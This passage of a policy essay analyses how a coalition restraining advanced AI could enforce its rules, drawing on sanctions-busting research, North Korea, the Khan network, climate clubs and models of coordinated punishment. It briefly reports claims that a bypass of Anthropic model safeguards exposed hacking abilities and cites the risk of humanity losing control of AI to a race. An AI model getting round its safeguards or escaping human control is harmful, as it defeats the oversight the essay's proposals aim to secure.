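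Most couriers carried the gold in hand luggage and kept to the UAE's legal limit of 50 kilograms per visit. Moving all 36 tons of the August shipments this way would have taken about 720 trips. The US government responded with new sanctions on the precious metals trade, which reduced Turkey's part in the scheme.

Turkey and the UAE were both American allies. Early finds that allies are far more likely than other countries to bust US sanctions through trade, because many of them have large, competitive economies and the alliance gives them political cover. Some of the closest allies of a restraint coalition's members might likewise support violators.

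Political sanctions busting works through aid, which costs the patron money, so it is rarer than sanctions busting through trade. Bryan Early expected it only where a government has a strong political motive, money to spare and no workable way to help through trade. The Soviet Union, China and Venezuela met these conditions when they supported Cuba, although China after the Cold War combined aid with trade. Fidel Castro sought out patrons, and their aid was essential to Cuba's long resistance to US sanctions.

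### The measured effect on success

Early reported in *Why Sanctions Busting Leads to Broken Sanctions Policies* (Cato Unbound, 2014) that support from even one major sanctions-busting trading partner made US sanctions 30 percent less likely to succeed in a given year and made Washington 7 percent more likely to give up. An increase of about $230 million in foreign aid to the sanctioned state made success about 9 percent less likely and failure 41 percent more likely. When aid fell by a similar amount, success became 9 percent more likely and failure 30 percent less likely, so a violator that relies on aid is vulnerable if its patron withdraws it.

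These effects apply to each year separately. Suppose sanctions have a 10 percent chance of succeeding each year when no state busts them. Their chance of succeeding within nine years is then 61 percent. If busting by one trading partner cuts the yearly chance by 30 percent, to 7 percent, the nine-year chance falls to 48 percent. On these numbers, one such partner is a serious obstacle but doesn't make the target immune. Early expects sanctions to succeed only rarely when the target has a lot of outside support.

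*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) covers a longer period, 1914 to 2000, and includes sanctions by countries other than the United States. It uses the term "black knight" for a state that helps the target offset sanctions. The table shows how often the target had such help.

| Goal of the sanctions | Target had help: successful cases | Target had help: failed cases |
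|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 9% | 10% |
| Change of regime | 16% | 22% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 0% | 27% |
| Weakening the target's military | 11% | 25% |
| Other major change of policy | 10% | 35% |
| All cases | 11% | 23% |

About 34 percent of all cases succeeded. Together with the last row, that figure implies a success rate of roughly 20 percent where the target had outside help and 37 percent where it did not. Outside help made almost no difference when the goal was modest, perhaps because few patrons think a small concession is worth resisting.

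The comparison does not prove that the patrons caused the failures, because they may have chosen to help governments that were already determined to resist. In a statistical appendix to the book that controlled for other factors, the estimated effect of outside help was still negative but no longer statistically significant. But one of those factors was the economic cost to the target. Patrons help largely by reducing that cost, so controlling for it may have hidden part of their effect.

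Early had another explanation for such weak results. Most earlier researchers had recorded only whether a target had a black knight at any time during the sanctions, not when the help came or how much there was. PoliSciData's *Why Black Knights Only Break Sanctions When Traders Join In* summarizes a 2011 article in which Early measured both. Political patrons had no clear effect by themselves, but they greatly reduced the sanctions' chance of success when commercial sanctions busters were also active.

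Removing one powerful patron may not be enough either. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* argued that sanctions had become more likely to succeed after the Cold War because the Soviet Union could no longer replace American aid. But all nine estimates in the appendix to the book by Hufbauer and colleagues suggest that sanctions imposed after 1989 did worse than earlier ones, although only four are statistically significant.

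Most of these cases concern ordinary trade, which many countries can replace. An arms embargo is closer to what a restraint coalition would attempt. According to the Hoover Institution, South Africa imported $130 million worth of arms in 1977, when the United Nations imposed an embargo, and $220 million ten years later. American consumer prices rose by almost 90 percent over that decade, so if these figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real value of the imports fell slightly. Even so, the embargo left South Africa well supplied. Frontier AI chips would be harder to replace, at least until another country learns to make them.

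### When there are more possible patrons

A violator may need only one patron. If each of n possible patrons refuses with probability 0.95, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all refuse is 0.95^n (second column of the table). With 40 possible patrons, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 99.6 percent to bring the chance that all refuse back up to 86 percent.

| Possible patrons | All refuse, independent decisions | All refuse, shared pressure |
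|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 88% |
| 20 | 36% | 72% |
| 40 | 13% | 65% |

Governments do not decide independently whether to supply or shelter violators, because a powerful coalition can pressure them all at once. In a Cato Unbound essay, Eric Lorber argues that American financial sanctions have worked this way since 2005. He says other countries comply because they depend on the US economy, so Washington does not have to build a coalition.

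The last column gives an invented example of shared pressure. In 80 percent of cases the pressure holds, and each possible patron refuses with probability 0.995. In the other 20 percent it breaks down, and each refuses with probability 0.77. Each patron still refuses 95 percent of the time on average, but all 40 are now five times as likely to refuse together as they would be if they decided independently. The drawback is that failures cluster, since about nine of the 40 would help the violator when the pressure breaks down.

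Many states also have nothing useful to offer. In *Cut Off*, an essay on access to frontier AI, Leicht is confident that middle powers cannot yet build their own frontier systems. If only five of the 40 states could supply what a violator needs, and they decided independently, there would be a 77 percent chance that all five refused. So the coalition should count the states able to help with the particular technology it forbids.

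The arithmetic is also too optimistic because each refusal leaves the remaining suppliers with less competition. They can then charge the violator more, and a government that turned down a small profit may accept a large one. Early warns that if the United States stops one country from busting sanctions, others may be ready to take its place.

Shared pressure is also weakest against the patrons that matter most. Dubai's traders had reason to fear losing access to the American financial system, but a major power with its own market, banks and weapons has less to fear. States already under heavy sanctions also have less to lose, and there are more of them than there used to be. *What's new in economic sanctions?* (Hufbauer and Jung, 2020) cites a rise from about 20 sanctions cases in force in 1960 to 170 in 2014. In a multipolar world, a coalition may deter dozens of small patrons and still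 fail because of one large one.

### North Korea's patrons

North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions within a week. By the end of 2017, the Council had banned most of the country's main exports, including coal, iron ore, seafood and textiles. It had also limited North Korea's imports of refined petroleum to 500,000 barrels a year and ordered other countries to send North Korean workers home within two years.

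China and Russia voted for all of these measures, yet China remained by far North Korea's largest trading partner. China opposed the nuclear program but feared that the collapse of North Korea's government would send refugees into China and put an American ally on its border. A UN panel of experts, created in 2009, regularly reported evasion, such as ships secretly transferring fuel and coal at sea.

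China and Russia later protected North Korea openly. In May 2022, after North Korea had resumed testing long-range missiles, the United States proposed tighter sanctions. China and Russia vetoed the resolution, though the other 13 members of the Council voted for it. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel's mandate, and China abstained. The mandate ended on 30 April.

By then the United States and its allies were accusing Russia of buying North Korean shells and missiles for its war in Ukraine, which would violate the arms embargo that Russia had voted for. The panel was looking into those reports when Russia ended the panel's work. In June 2024 Russia and North Korea signed a mutual defense treaty, and that autumn North Korea sent thousands of troops to fight for Russia.

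The Council's voting rules explain why the panel ended but the sanctions did not. The panel's mandate needed renewing every year, so one veto could end it. The sanctions have no expiry date, and the United States, Britain or France could veto any attempt to lift them, so they remain legally binding even though two permanent members oppose tightening them. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries set up their own monitoring team, but it has no UN mandate and includes neither China nor Russia. A restraint coalition could give its inspectors a mandate with no expiry date, so that only a vote could end it.

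Patrons do not fully explain why North Korea has the bomb. The broadest sanctions came about ten years after its first test, too late to prevent it from acquiring the weapon. Chinese trade helped the government survive those sanctions, but nobody knows whether North Korea would have disarmed if China had enforced them strictly.

Russia wanted ammunition and soldiers, which North Korea could supply, and this motive doesn't fit neatly into either of Early's categories. A state that violated a ban on advanced AI might likewise win protection by letting its patrons use the forbidden system. Patrons would gain more by protecting the owners of more capable systems.

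### The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to get a license before giving any foreign national access to two of its AI models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public and restricted access to the more sensitive Mythos 5.

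Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another company had warned officials about a way to bypass safeguards and access the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had revealed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone.

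On 26 June, the department exempted some trusted partners from the controls on Mythos 5. Four days later it withdrew the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic then said Fable 5 would return worldwide the next day, DW reported.

The United States did not give up the models itself, so this was not an act of restraint, but it is still useful evidence about what happens when a leading supplier cuts off its customers. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that once foreign governments and companies have seen access disappear overnight, they treat dependence on American AI as a risk and look for alternatives, many of them Chinese open-weight models.

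Graylin and Rosenwasser point to three announcements soon after the directive and say that none of them was a coincidence. The Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu) launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana AI then launched Fugu Ultra, which it advertised in *Sakana Fugu* as offering frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

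The timing suggests that the directive affected the marketing. GMT8 Press' *After the ban of the strongest Anthropic model, Zhifu announced the full* (2026), a translated news item, quotes Zhipu's announcement, which refers to moments when advanced models "suddenly become unavailable". The article also says Zhipu opened the model to subscribers at 17:21. Anthropic had said it received the directive at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. If both reports are accurate, Zhipu probably chose the time to refer to the directive.

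But the directive cannot have caused Z.ai to develop the model. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*), and a model that size cannot be trained in a day. Z.ai was also releasing new models every few months regardless of the directive. It released GLM-5 in February and GLM-5.1 in March. Codersera's *GLM 5.2 Just Launched* noted that GLM-5.1 had also gone to paying subscribers first, with its weights following later. Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, as SemiAnalysis records, more than six weeks after Washington had withdrawn the directive.

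Sakana AI had already published test results for a beta version of Fugu Ultra in April, so the product was not a response to the directive either. It also works by coordinating other companies' models, so an export control could affect it too if some of those models are American. Rio's model might have been a quick adaptation of Qwen, but two days is very little time for a city government to decide on, build and publish one.

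Customers' behavior would be better evidence for Graylin and Rosenwasser's argument than product launch dates. If the directive drove users away, many should have switched during the 18 days it was in force and stayed away after Fable 5 returned. Graylin and Rosenwasser instead report a longer trend on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

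Most of that rise could have happened before June, and price is an obvious alternative explanation. Willison found that most providers charged $4.40 per million tokens (fragments of text) of output from GLM-5.2, compared with $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The June launches are weak evidence for the argument, though it may still be right about the longer term, because governments and companies take years to change the systems they depend on.

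The main lesson of the episode for a restraint coalition is that alternative suppliers were ready before the denial began. An open-weight developer is an unusual supplier because it can help a violator it has never heard of and can't withdraw the help afterwards. The state that permits a model's release may not intend to help violators. This matters most for a ban on pathogen design, because a copied model may be all the AI a violator needs.

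The directive also shows the danger of restricting people by nationality. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that up to 70 percent of the technical staff at leading American AI companies are foreign-born. A coalition that barred such staff from their own work could give them a reason to move to an outsider.

### Reaching private violators through host states

A *host state* is a state where a private violator operates, with or without the government's knowledge. The coalition generally needs that government's help, because foreign officials can't search a building, seize chips or arrest anyone there without permission unless the coalition is willing to use force. Sanctions on the violator may also achieve little if it has no exports or foreign bank accounts.

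Some host states cannot stop the violator. They may have no law against what it is doing, too few inspectors, or no experts who can recognize a forbidden experiment. Threats don't give such a government the missing skills, and sanctions may leave it with less money for inspectors. It needs model laws, training, equipment and perhaps joint inspections, and providing them adds to the enforcement burden.

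An unwilling host could act but prefers not to. It may profit from the violator's business, share its aims or hope to use its results. Assistance would be wasted on this government or might help it avoid detection. The coalition has to make sheltering the violator costly, for instance through trade sanctions or the financial blacklisting that governments have used against countries with lax money-laundering controls.

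Deterring a host state can be easier than deterring the violator itself. A host that earns only rent and taxes from a secret laboratory has much less to gain than the people running it, so a modest penalty may be enough. Deterrence becomes harder if the host expects to share in the forbidden capability, because it then stands to gain about as much as the violator.

A government that is unwilling to stop violators has good reason to claim that it is unable to. The coalition can test the claim by offering help with specific tasks, such as checking customs records or inspecting a suspected site. A government that keeps refusing free help is probably unwilling, although it may distrust foreign inspectors near its military bases. The test also takes time, and building a competent inspectorate may take years. Someone with a copied model might finish a pathogen design much sooner, so the coalition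 may have to send its own experts before it knows whether the government is unwilling or unable.

### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

Several kinds of state hosted Abdul Qadeer Khan's nuclear smuggling network. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s and took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs. He became a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. From the late 1980s, he and his partners also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

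Malaysia was a largely unwitting host. A factory there made thousands of centrifuge parts for Libya, and the company that owned the factory said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on such exports until 2010, and even a well-meaning government would have needed someone who could recognize the parts to stop them.

Dubai was the network's trading hub. Early argues that this was part of a pattern, because Dubai had grown rich partly by helping Iran get around sanctions. More than 8,000 Iranian-owned businesses operated there, and over 200 ships left for Iran every day. Inspectors would have had trouble finding a few crates of centrifuge parts in all that traffic, and the government had little reason to look. The UAE adopted an export control law in 2007.

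Pakistan protected Khan. In October 2003 the United States and its allies intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which gave up its nuclear program two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him almost immediately, and Pakistan never let foreign investigators question him in person. How much the government had known about his sales is still in dispute. Pakistan already had nuclear weapons and was an important American partner in Afghanistan, so the United States was reluctant to punish it.

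The network's exposure helped persuade the UN Security Council to adopt Resolution 1540 in April 2004. The resolution forbids states to support private groups that try to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also make such attempts a crime, secure dangerous materials and control their export. The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so it binds even countries that have not joined the treaties banning these weapons. A similar resolution would be useful to a restraint coalition, because the coalition's own treaty would not bind outsiders.

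The resolution treats most states with weak controls as unable, rather than unwilling, to stop violators. It asks states to request help if they lack the necessary laws or skills, and invites other states to provide it. A committee collects national reports and matches requests for help with offers, but it does not investigate violations or impose penalties. The resolution also requires "appropriate effective" controls without defining the phrase, so a government can pass a law, report it to the committee and do little to enforce it.

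Part of the legal basis for restricting pathogen design therefore already exists. Every state must forbid private groups from developing biological weapons, with or without AI. But the resolution does not mention AI models, and it does not forbid peaceful research, even if the result could also serve as a weapon. No comparable resolution requires states to stop private groups from training more capable AI.

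The UN Security Council could adopt a version of Resolution 1540 for AI if its five permanent members agreed. They might agree more readily to restrict private groups than states, because no government wants a secret group on its territory to acquire a decisive weapon. All five had nuclear weapons when the Council adopted Resolution 1540, and they gave up none of them. An AI version might similarly leave governments free to build the systems it denied to everyone else. Any permanent member could still veto penalties against a host state it wanted to protect.

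## Why members may stop paying for enforcement

Even if the Security Council authorizes penalties, states have to carry them out at their own expense. A government that bans chip sales to a violator loses revenue and may face retaliation. Every country that fears the violator benefits from the ban, including those that kept trading with it, so each member would prefer to let the others enforce it. Economists call this free-riding. It lowers f, the chance that the coalition carries out a penalty, and M, the most its members will pay.

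### How few states will pay

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many states would stay in a treaty that nobody can force them to join. In a simple version of his model, a state that restrains itself gives up c and provides a benefit of b to every state, including itself. Suppose there are 100 identical states, with c = 10 and b = 1. If k states restrain themselves, each of them gets k − 10 and each outsider gets k. A state acting alone would give up 10 to gain 1, so it doesn't restrain itself. States that decide together break even once there are c/b = 10 of them.

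The size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number that is at least c/b, which is ten here. If one of the ten members left, the other nine would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would stop too, and the one that left would gain nothing. An eleventh state has no reason to join, because it already gets 10 without joining and would get only 1 as a member. Ten states therefore join and ninety free-ride. The ten only break even, so Barrett's own rule, under which members act only if they strictly gain, gives eleven.

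| Value of one state's restraint to each state (b) | Members | Total gain if all 100 states restrained themselves | Total gain with the stable coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 1 | 10 | 9,000 | 900 |
| 5 | 2 | 49,000 | 980 |

The more valuable restraint is, the fewer states cooperate. When it is very valuable, even a few members have reason to continue, so a state can leave without fearing that the rest will give up.

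Members might try to keep everyone in by threatening to abandon the treaty for good if anyone leaves. Barrett considers this threat empty, because carrying it out would hurt the remaining members and they would soon renegotiate. He also examines a milder threat, in which the others suspend their restraint until the defector makes amends by being the only one to exercise restraint. With 100 states, each of the other 99 would get a payoff of 1 while they punished the defector and 90 if they forgave it at once. With these values of b and c, even the milder threat is credible only if there are no more than eleven states.

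The same arithmetic applies to enforcement if c is the cost of joining an embargo and b is what one more participant is worth to everyone. But real states are not identical, and a large one may gain enough from enforcement to pay for it alone. In the basic model of *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015), a country acting alone makes an effort to cut carbon emissions that is proportional to its share of the world economy, because it ignores the benefit to everyone else. The average effort, as a fraction of the ideal, is then the sum of the squares of the countries' shares. Two equal powers would make half the ideal effort, and ten would make a tenth. With actual national incomes, the figure was about 12 percent.

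If enforcement follows a similar pattern, a multipolar world will underfund it more than a world with one or two dominant powers, even if total wealth and the danger are the same.

### When one violator can ruin everyone

In Barrett's model, each state's restraint adds the same amount of safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between states could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether. If so, restraint on superintelligence is instead a weakest-link good, meaning that everyone's safety depends on the least restrained state.

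The economist Jack Hirshleifer analyzed such goods in 1983 by imagining a circular island where each citizen builds the part of the sea wall that borders his own land. A storm floods the whole island through the lowest part, so nobody benefits from building higher than that.

Suppose again that each of 100 states loses 10 by restraining itself, but that each gains 100 if all of them do so and nothing if even one does not. A state now has to estimate the chance that all 99 others will comply. The table assumes that they decide independently.

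| Chance that each other state complies | Chance that all 99 comply | Expected benefit of complying | Is it worth a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 37 | Yes |
| 98% | 14% | 14 | Yes |
| 97% | 5% | 5 | No |
| 95% | 0.6% | 0.6 | No |

This is better than Barrett's case in that a state that trusts the others has no reason to free-ride, because its own lapse would ruin the result for itself too. But a drop in its confidence from 98 to 97 percent is enough to make it leave, which gives the others a reason to leave too. Raising the stakes tenfold would help little, since each state would still need to be about 95.5 percent sure of each of the others. A government that hopes to build superintelligence first and keep control of it would need even more confidence in the others, because it gives up more than 10 by complying.

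The weakest-link case also strengthens the motive to enforce. In Barrett's example, each member gains 1 from bringing in one more free-rider, but here each gains 100 from stopping the only violator. A member that could stop the violator alone at a cost of 30 would do so rather than see it succeed. But it would still prefer another member to pay, so they may all wait too long.

Members have less reason to pay for enforcement as the number of violators grows. Suppose a member can spend 5 to raise the chance of stopping one violator from 50 to 90 percent. If there are no other violators, the expected benefit is 40. If there are nine others and the coalition has a 90 percent chance of stopping each of them, the benefit is about 15. If that chance is only 50 percent, the benefit falls to less than 0.1, far below the 5 spent. Enforcement is worth paying for only while other members are enforcing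 well elsewhere, so when one member cuts back, the rest have a reason to do the same.

These examples exaggerate the fragility because they assume that any violator left alone is certain to succeed. If each violator has a 1 percent chance of success per year, cutting their number from 20 to 10 reduces the yearly risk from about 18 to 10 percent, which is worthwhile even though ten remain. A ban on pathogen design is probably closer to this case, since each secret laboratory adds its own chance of an outbreak and most outbreaks would not kill everyone. Members are less likely to give up on such a ban because of one violator, but they are more tempted to let others pay for enforcing it.

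### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposes to counter free-riding by linking the treaty to something else that states want. Members of his climate club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions, such as $25 per ton, and put a uniform tariff on everything they import from non-members. The tariff doesn't depend on how much carbon went into the goods, because its purpose is to make countries join.

A tariff can target one outsider while members continue to cooperate, unlike a threat to dissolve the treaty. A small tariff can also benefit the country that imposes it, since foreign sellers absorb part of it by lowering their prices. In Nordhaus's model, an extra American tariff of 1 percent on Chinese goods raises US national income by 0.1 percent and lowers China's by 0.018 percent. Members can therefore profit from punishing outsiders, so they have no reason to leave the punishment to others.

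In one example, the carbon price is $25, all the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join too. The table shows the country's yearly gain or loss in billions of 2011 dollars.

| Tariff on non-members | If the US joins | If it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, the United States does best by staying out and benefiting from other countries' emissions cuts. With a tariff, it would lose $15.6 billion a year in trade as an outsider and gain $36.7 billion as a member by taxing the remaining outsiders. That gain shrinks as more countries join, because fewer outsiders are left to tax.

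Nordhaus then divided the world into 15 regions and simulated clubs with four carbon prices and tariffs from zero to 10 percent. With no tariff, no region joined at any price. At carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, every region joined if the tariff was 2 percent or more. At $50, a 5 percent tariff secured over 90 percent of the possible benefit. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff.

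A club that demands a $100 carbon price does badly because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the loss from the tariff stays the same. A club with few members also can't punish outsiders much, since only members charge the tariff. At medium tariffs, the world's average carbon price was lower when the club demanded $100 than when it demanded $50.

Small trade penalties seem better suited to minor demands than to a coalition's demand that other states give up superintelligence. Some governments may value superintelligence far more than anything they would lose through a tariff of a few percent.

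Later research supports the basic design but predicts that it would achieve less. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, estimate that a climate club could achieve 33 to 68 percent of the global optimum. Carbon border taxes, which don't penalize countries for staying out of the club, would achieve only 3.4 percent of what ideal carbon pricing could.

The design also depends on outsiders not retaliating. Nordhaus assumes that states will amend trade law to prohibit retaliation against the club, and he leaves retaliation out of his model. A major power that rejected a ban on advanced AI would be unlikely to accept such a rule.

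Some penalties do not pay for themselves. A country that refuses to export chips gives up the sale and collects no tariff. The MIRI agreement relies heavily on withholding chips and chipmaking machines, so the states that control their supply would bear a large part of the cost, while everyone would share the protection.

Members could compensate those states, but Nordhaus warns that bargaining over shares can break up a coalition. Suppose that three members gain 300 in total, divide it equally and can change the division by majority vote. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of them 115 to change sides. The bargaining can continue indefinitely, because under any division some two members could both do better. Nordhaus avoids the problem by ruling out payments between members, though he suggests that the poorest countries might be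 exempt. A restraint coalition with a large enforcement burden can't avoid it so easily, but it could fix each member's contribution by a formula, such as a share of national income, and make the formula hard to reopen.

### When outsiders trade with one another

A trade penalty costs an outsider little if the outsider has other customers. As outsiders trade more with each other, a smaller share of their trade is with the coalition, and they can redirect more of the sales that a penalty blocks.

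Suppose that an outsider exports $100 billion worth of goods a year and the coalition stops buying from it. It sells some of the rejected goods to other outsiders at a 20 percent discount and cannot sell the rest. If s is the share of its exports that used to go to members, and a is the share of those lost sales that it can redirect, its lost revenue in billions of dollars is

100 × s × (1 − 0.8a)

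| Exports that went to members (s) | Lost sales redirected (a) | Lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | $59 billion |
| 50% | 50% | $30 billion |
| 30% | 80% | $11 billion |

Between the first and last rows, the coalition's share of the outsider's exports falls by a little more than half, but the penalty falls by about four-fifths. If accepting the coalition's limits would cost this outsider $25 billion a year, it would join in the first two cases and stay out in the third.

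One member's departure can lead to others. A member that leaves takes its market out of the coalition and opens it to outsiders, which shrinks the penalty for other members thinking of leaving. Conversely, each new member increases the penalty. A patron that buys whatever the coalition refuses can reduce the penalty as much as many small outsiders can.

Middle powers and EU members are already responding to "weaponised trade" by making agreements with one another, according to an essay in *G7 France*, a volume on the Évian summit. The European Union has concluded three since April 2025, with India, Australia and the South American bloc Mercosur. Whether such agreements would weaken a restraint coalition depends on who joins it. If the EU, India and Australia were all members, closer trade among them would make expulsion more damaging, but if they all stayed out, it would reduce the harm from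 the coalition's penalties.

### When punishers survive

Researchers who study evolution have a similar puzzle. If punishing cheats harms the punisher and benefits the whole group, individuals who punish should do worse than those who leave it to others, and the habit should die out. *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) offers a possible solution, a model in which punishers coordinate, as people in small societies do through gossip and discussion. Earlier models had assumed that punishers act alone and automatically.

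In the main example, the model forms groups of 18 at random. Some individuals inherit a willingness to punish, and they begin by making a small sacrifice to signal it. If too few others signal, they neither cooperate nor punish. If enough do, they cooperate and together punish anyone who doesn't. Other individuals start by cheating but cooperate after being punished. The sacrifice has to be large enough that nobody gains by signaling and then leaving the punishing to others.

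Punishers also lose less, both individually and in total, when more members punish. With n punishers, each loses k/n², so the group loses k/n. A lone punisher would lose 1.5 times what a member gives up to cooperate. Four punishers would each lose about 0.09 times that amount, or 0.38 times in total.

Individuals who are willing to punish alone cannot spread unless a single punisher gains at least as much from the resulting cooperation as they lose by disciplining the whole group. Those who punish only when others support them can survive. Their advantage comes entirely from groups with just enough punishers, where cooperation would collapse if any of them stopped. In groups with more than enough, each punisher would do better by leaving the punishing to the others.

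A population with no punishers is also stable if groups form at random, so punishers must already be fairly common before evolution favors them. They can spread even when rare if group members are slightly related and cooperation is beneficial enough. When the rule requires at least four punishers in a group of 18, groups achieve about two-thirds of the gains from cooperation that stricter thresholds would allow. A minority of punishers can therefore be enough, and individuals who cooperate without punishing do not displace them.

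States can imitate the conditional promise by committing to sanctions only if enough others take part, which spares them the burden of acting alone. A government could make its promise believable by taking on some burden in advance, such as passing the necessary laws or paying into a common fund. Sanctions also tend to burden each member less when more states join, because any retaliation is spread across more targets. But the assumption that each punisher's burden falls with the square of the number of punishers suits a crowd confronting one person, and nobody has shown that it holds for trade sanctions.

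The rest of the model applies less well to states. States do not multiply when their policies succeed, so the results don't predict what governments will choose. The model also includes many groups, some of which happen to contain enough punishers, but a global ban on superintelligence has only one group, which may not survive a failure.

The model also assumes that a greatly outnumbered target is unlikely to hurt the punishers. The title of *Coordinated Punishment Does Not Proliferate When Defectors Can Also Punish Cooperators* (2014) states the main objection. A small outsider facing a large coalition may be nearly as helpless as the model's cheats, but a major power is not.

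*A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew, 2007), a comment on a model by other researchers, describes another way for punishment to spread. Punishers can increase in number even when they start out rare if individuals can opt out of the group's project and live by some solitary activity instead. States have no such option if the danger is an AI that could harm people everywhere, because staying out of the treaty wouldn't protect them.

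### An embargo led by middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that could begin without the United States or China. Middle powers have some economic weight but little chance of winning a race to superintelligence. According to the proposal, if they do nothing, they can only ally with a superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

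Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and stop importing their AI services. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, the penalties would escalate to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defense. The treaty would name the penalty for each breach in advance, and all members would impose it together. These measures would start only once the signatories had at least 20 percent of the world's GDP and 20 percent of its population.

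These rules address free-riding directly. Like the punishers in Boyd and colleagues' model, members don't contribute to enforcement until enough others have committed themselves. Article XII of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is weaker in this respect, because a member "may" act against a state that is trying to build superintelligence but can also wait for another member to do so. Members would normally try trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council first.

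The members would bear most of the cost at first. They would lose export sales, the use of American or Chinese AI services, and, once they moved from taxing trade to banning it, their tariff revenue. According to the proposal, joint action would spread retaliation across the whole coalition. But the target chooses where to retaliate, and the United States could threaten the member most dependent on it while offering another an exemption. The coalition could penalize members that gave in, but the remaining members would have to bear the cost of that too.

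The European Union and India together have roughly 21 percent of world GDP at market exchange rates and 23 percent of world population, so they could meet the 20 percent threshold and activate the treaty on their own. But they might not be able to do a superpower much economic harm. If it exported a tenth of its output and sold a fifth of those exports to members, a complete embargo would affect sales worth 2 percent of its output, and it could redirect some of them. A government that expected superintelligence to make it the dominant world power would probably accept such a loss.

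The proposal acknowledges that even complete economic isolation may not stop superpowers once they believe superintelligence is within reach. Its plan depends on acting early and on the coalition growing until each superpower fears that the other will join and leave it isolated. That fear would be weak while the coalition held only a fifth of the market.

A coalition may have more power than its share of GDP suggests if it sells things that others can't easily replace. The Jacques Delors Institute's *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) identifies 41 products for which China gets more than 80 percent of its imports from the European Union, and 67 for which the United States does. These products include insulin, ingredients for medicines, and specialized machinery for farming and papermaking. The institute considers them hard to replace quickly and says the EU would have more leverage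 if it coordinated export controls with Japan.

However, these figures are shares of imports, and a country that makes most of its own supply can manage without the rest. Withholding insulin would also endanger patients who have no influence over AI policy, which many European governments would find intolerable. Forethought suggests that middle powers can keep some leverage by building industries that complement powerful AI, such as robots, batteries and semiconductors. Withholding those goods would be more closely related to the violation, and they should become more valuable as AI improves.

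Chips matter most for a ban on more capable AI. A coalition of the EU and India would control sales of new EUV machines, but not TSMC's existing factories in Taiwan. Adding Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would probably do more for enforcement than adding the same amount of GDP elsewhere. All three have close security ties to the United States, which would make it hard for them to join an embargo against it.

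A coalition led by the superpowers would find it much easier to enforce restraint through trade. The MIRI Technical Governance Team points out that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. Losing that trade would be a severe penalty for almost every other country, but the threat of it would do little to deter the coalition's two founders, the United States and China.

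### Market access in exchange for safety tests

A second proposal is much less demanding. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarizes a commentary in which Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU members combine their markets. AI companies could sell there only if they met common safety requirements, including independent audits and tests before release. The governments could also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system.

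The market share that members need depends on how much their rules cost a company. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion in profit a year. If the tests cost it $1 billion a year, it will comply to keep a market that provides more than 5 percent of its profit. If members instead demanded that it stop building more capable models, and it expected this to cost $30 billion a year, complying would cost it more than losing every customer in the world. Members can therefore use market access to secure tests and audits fairly easily, but they may not be able to secure a halt at any market share.

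Developers would pay for the tests and pass some of the cost on to their customers. Members would lose more if a company refused the tests and left, because their businesses would have to do without its models while competitors elsewhere used them. This gives each member a reason to make exceptions. A company could offer one country early access to a powerful untested model, and that country would gain an advantage while still benefiting from the safety rules the others enforced.

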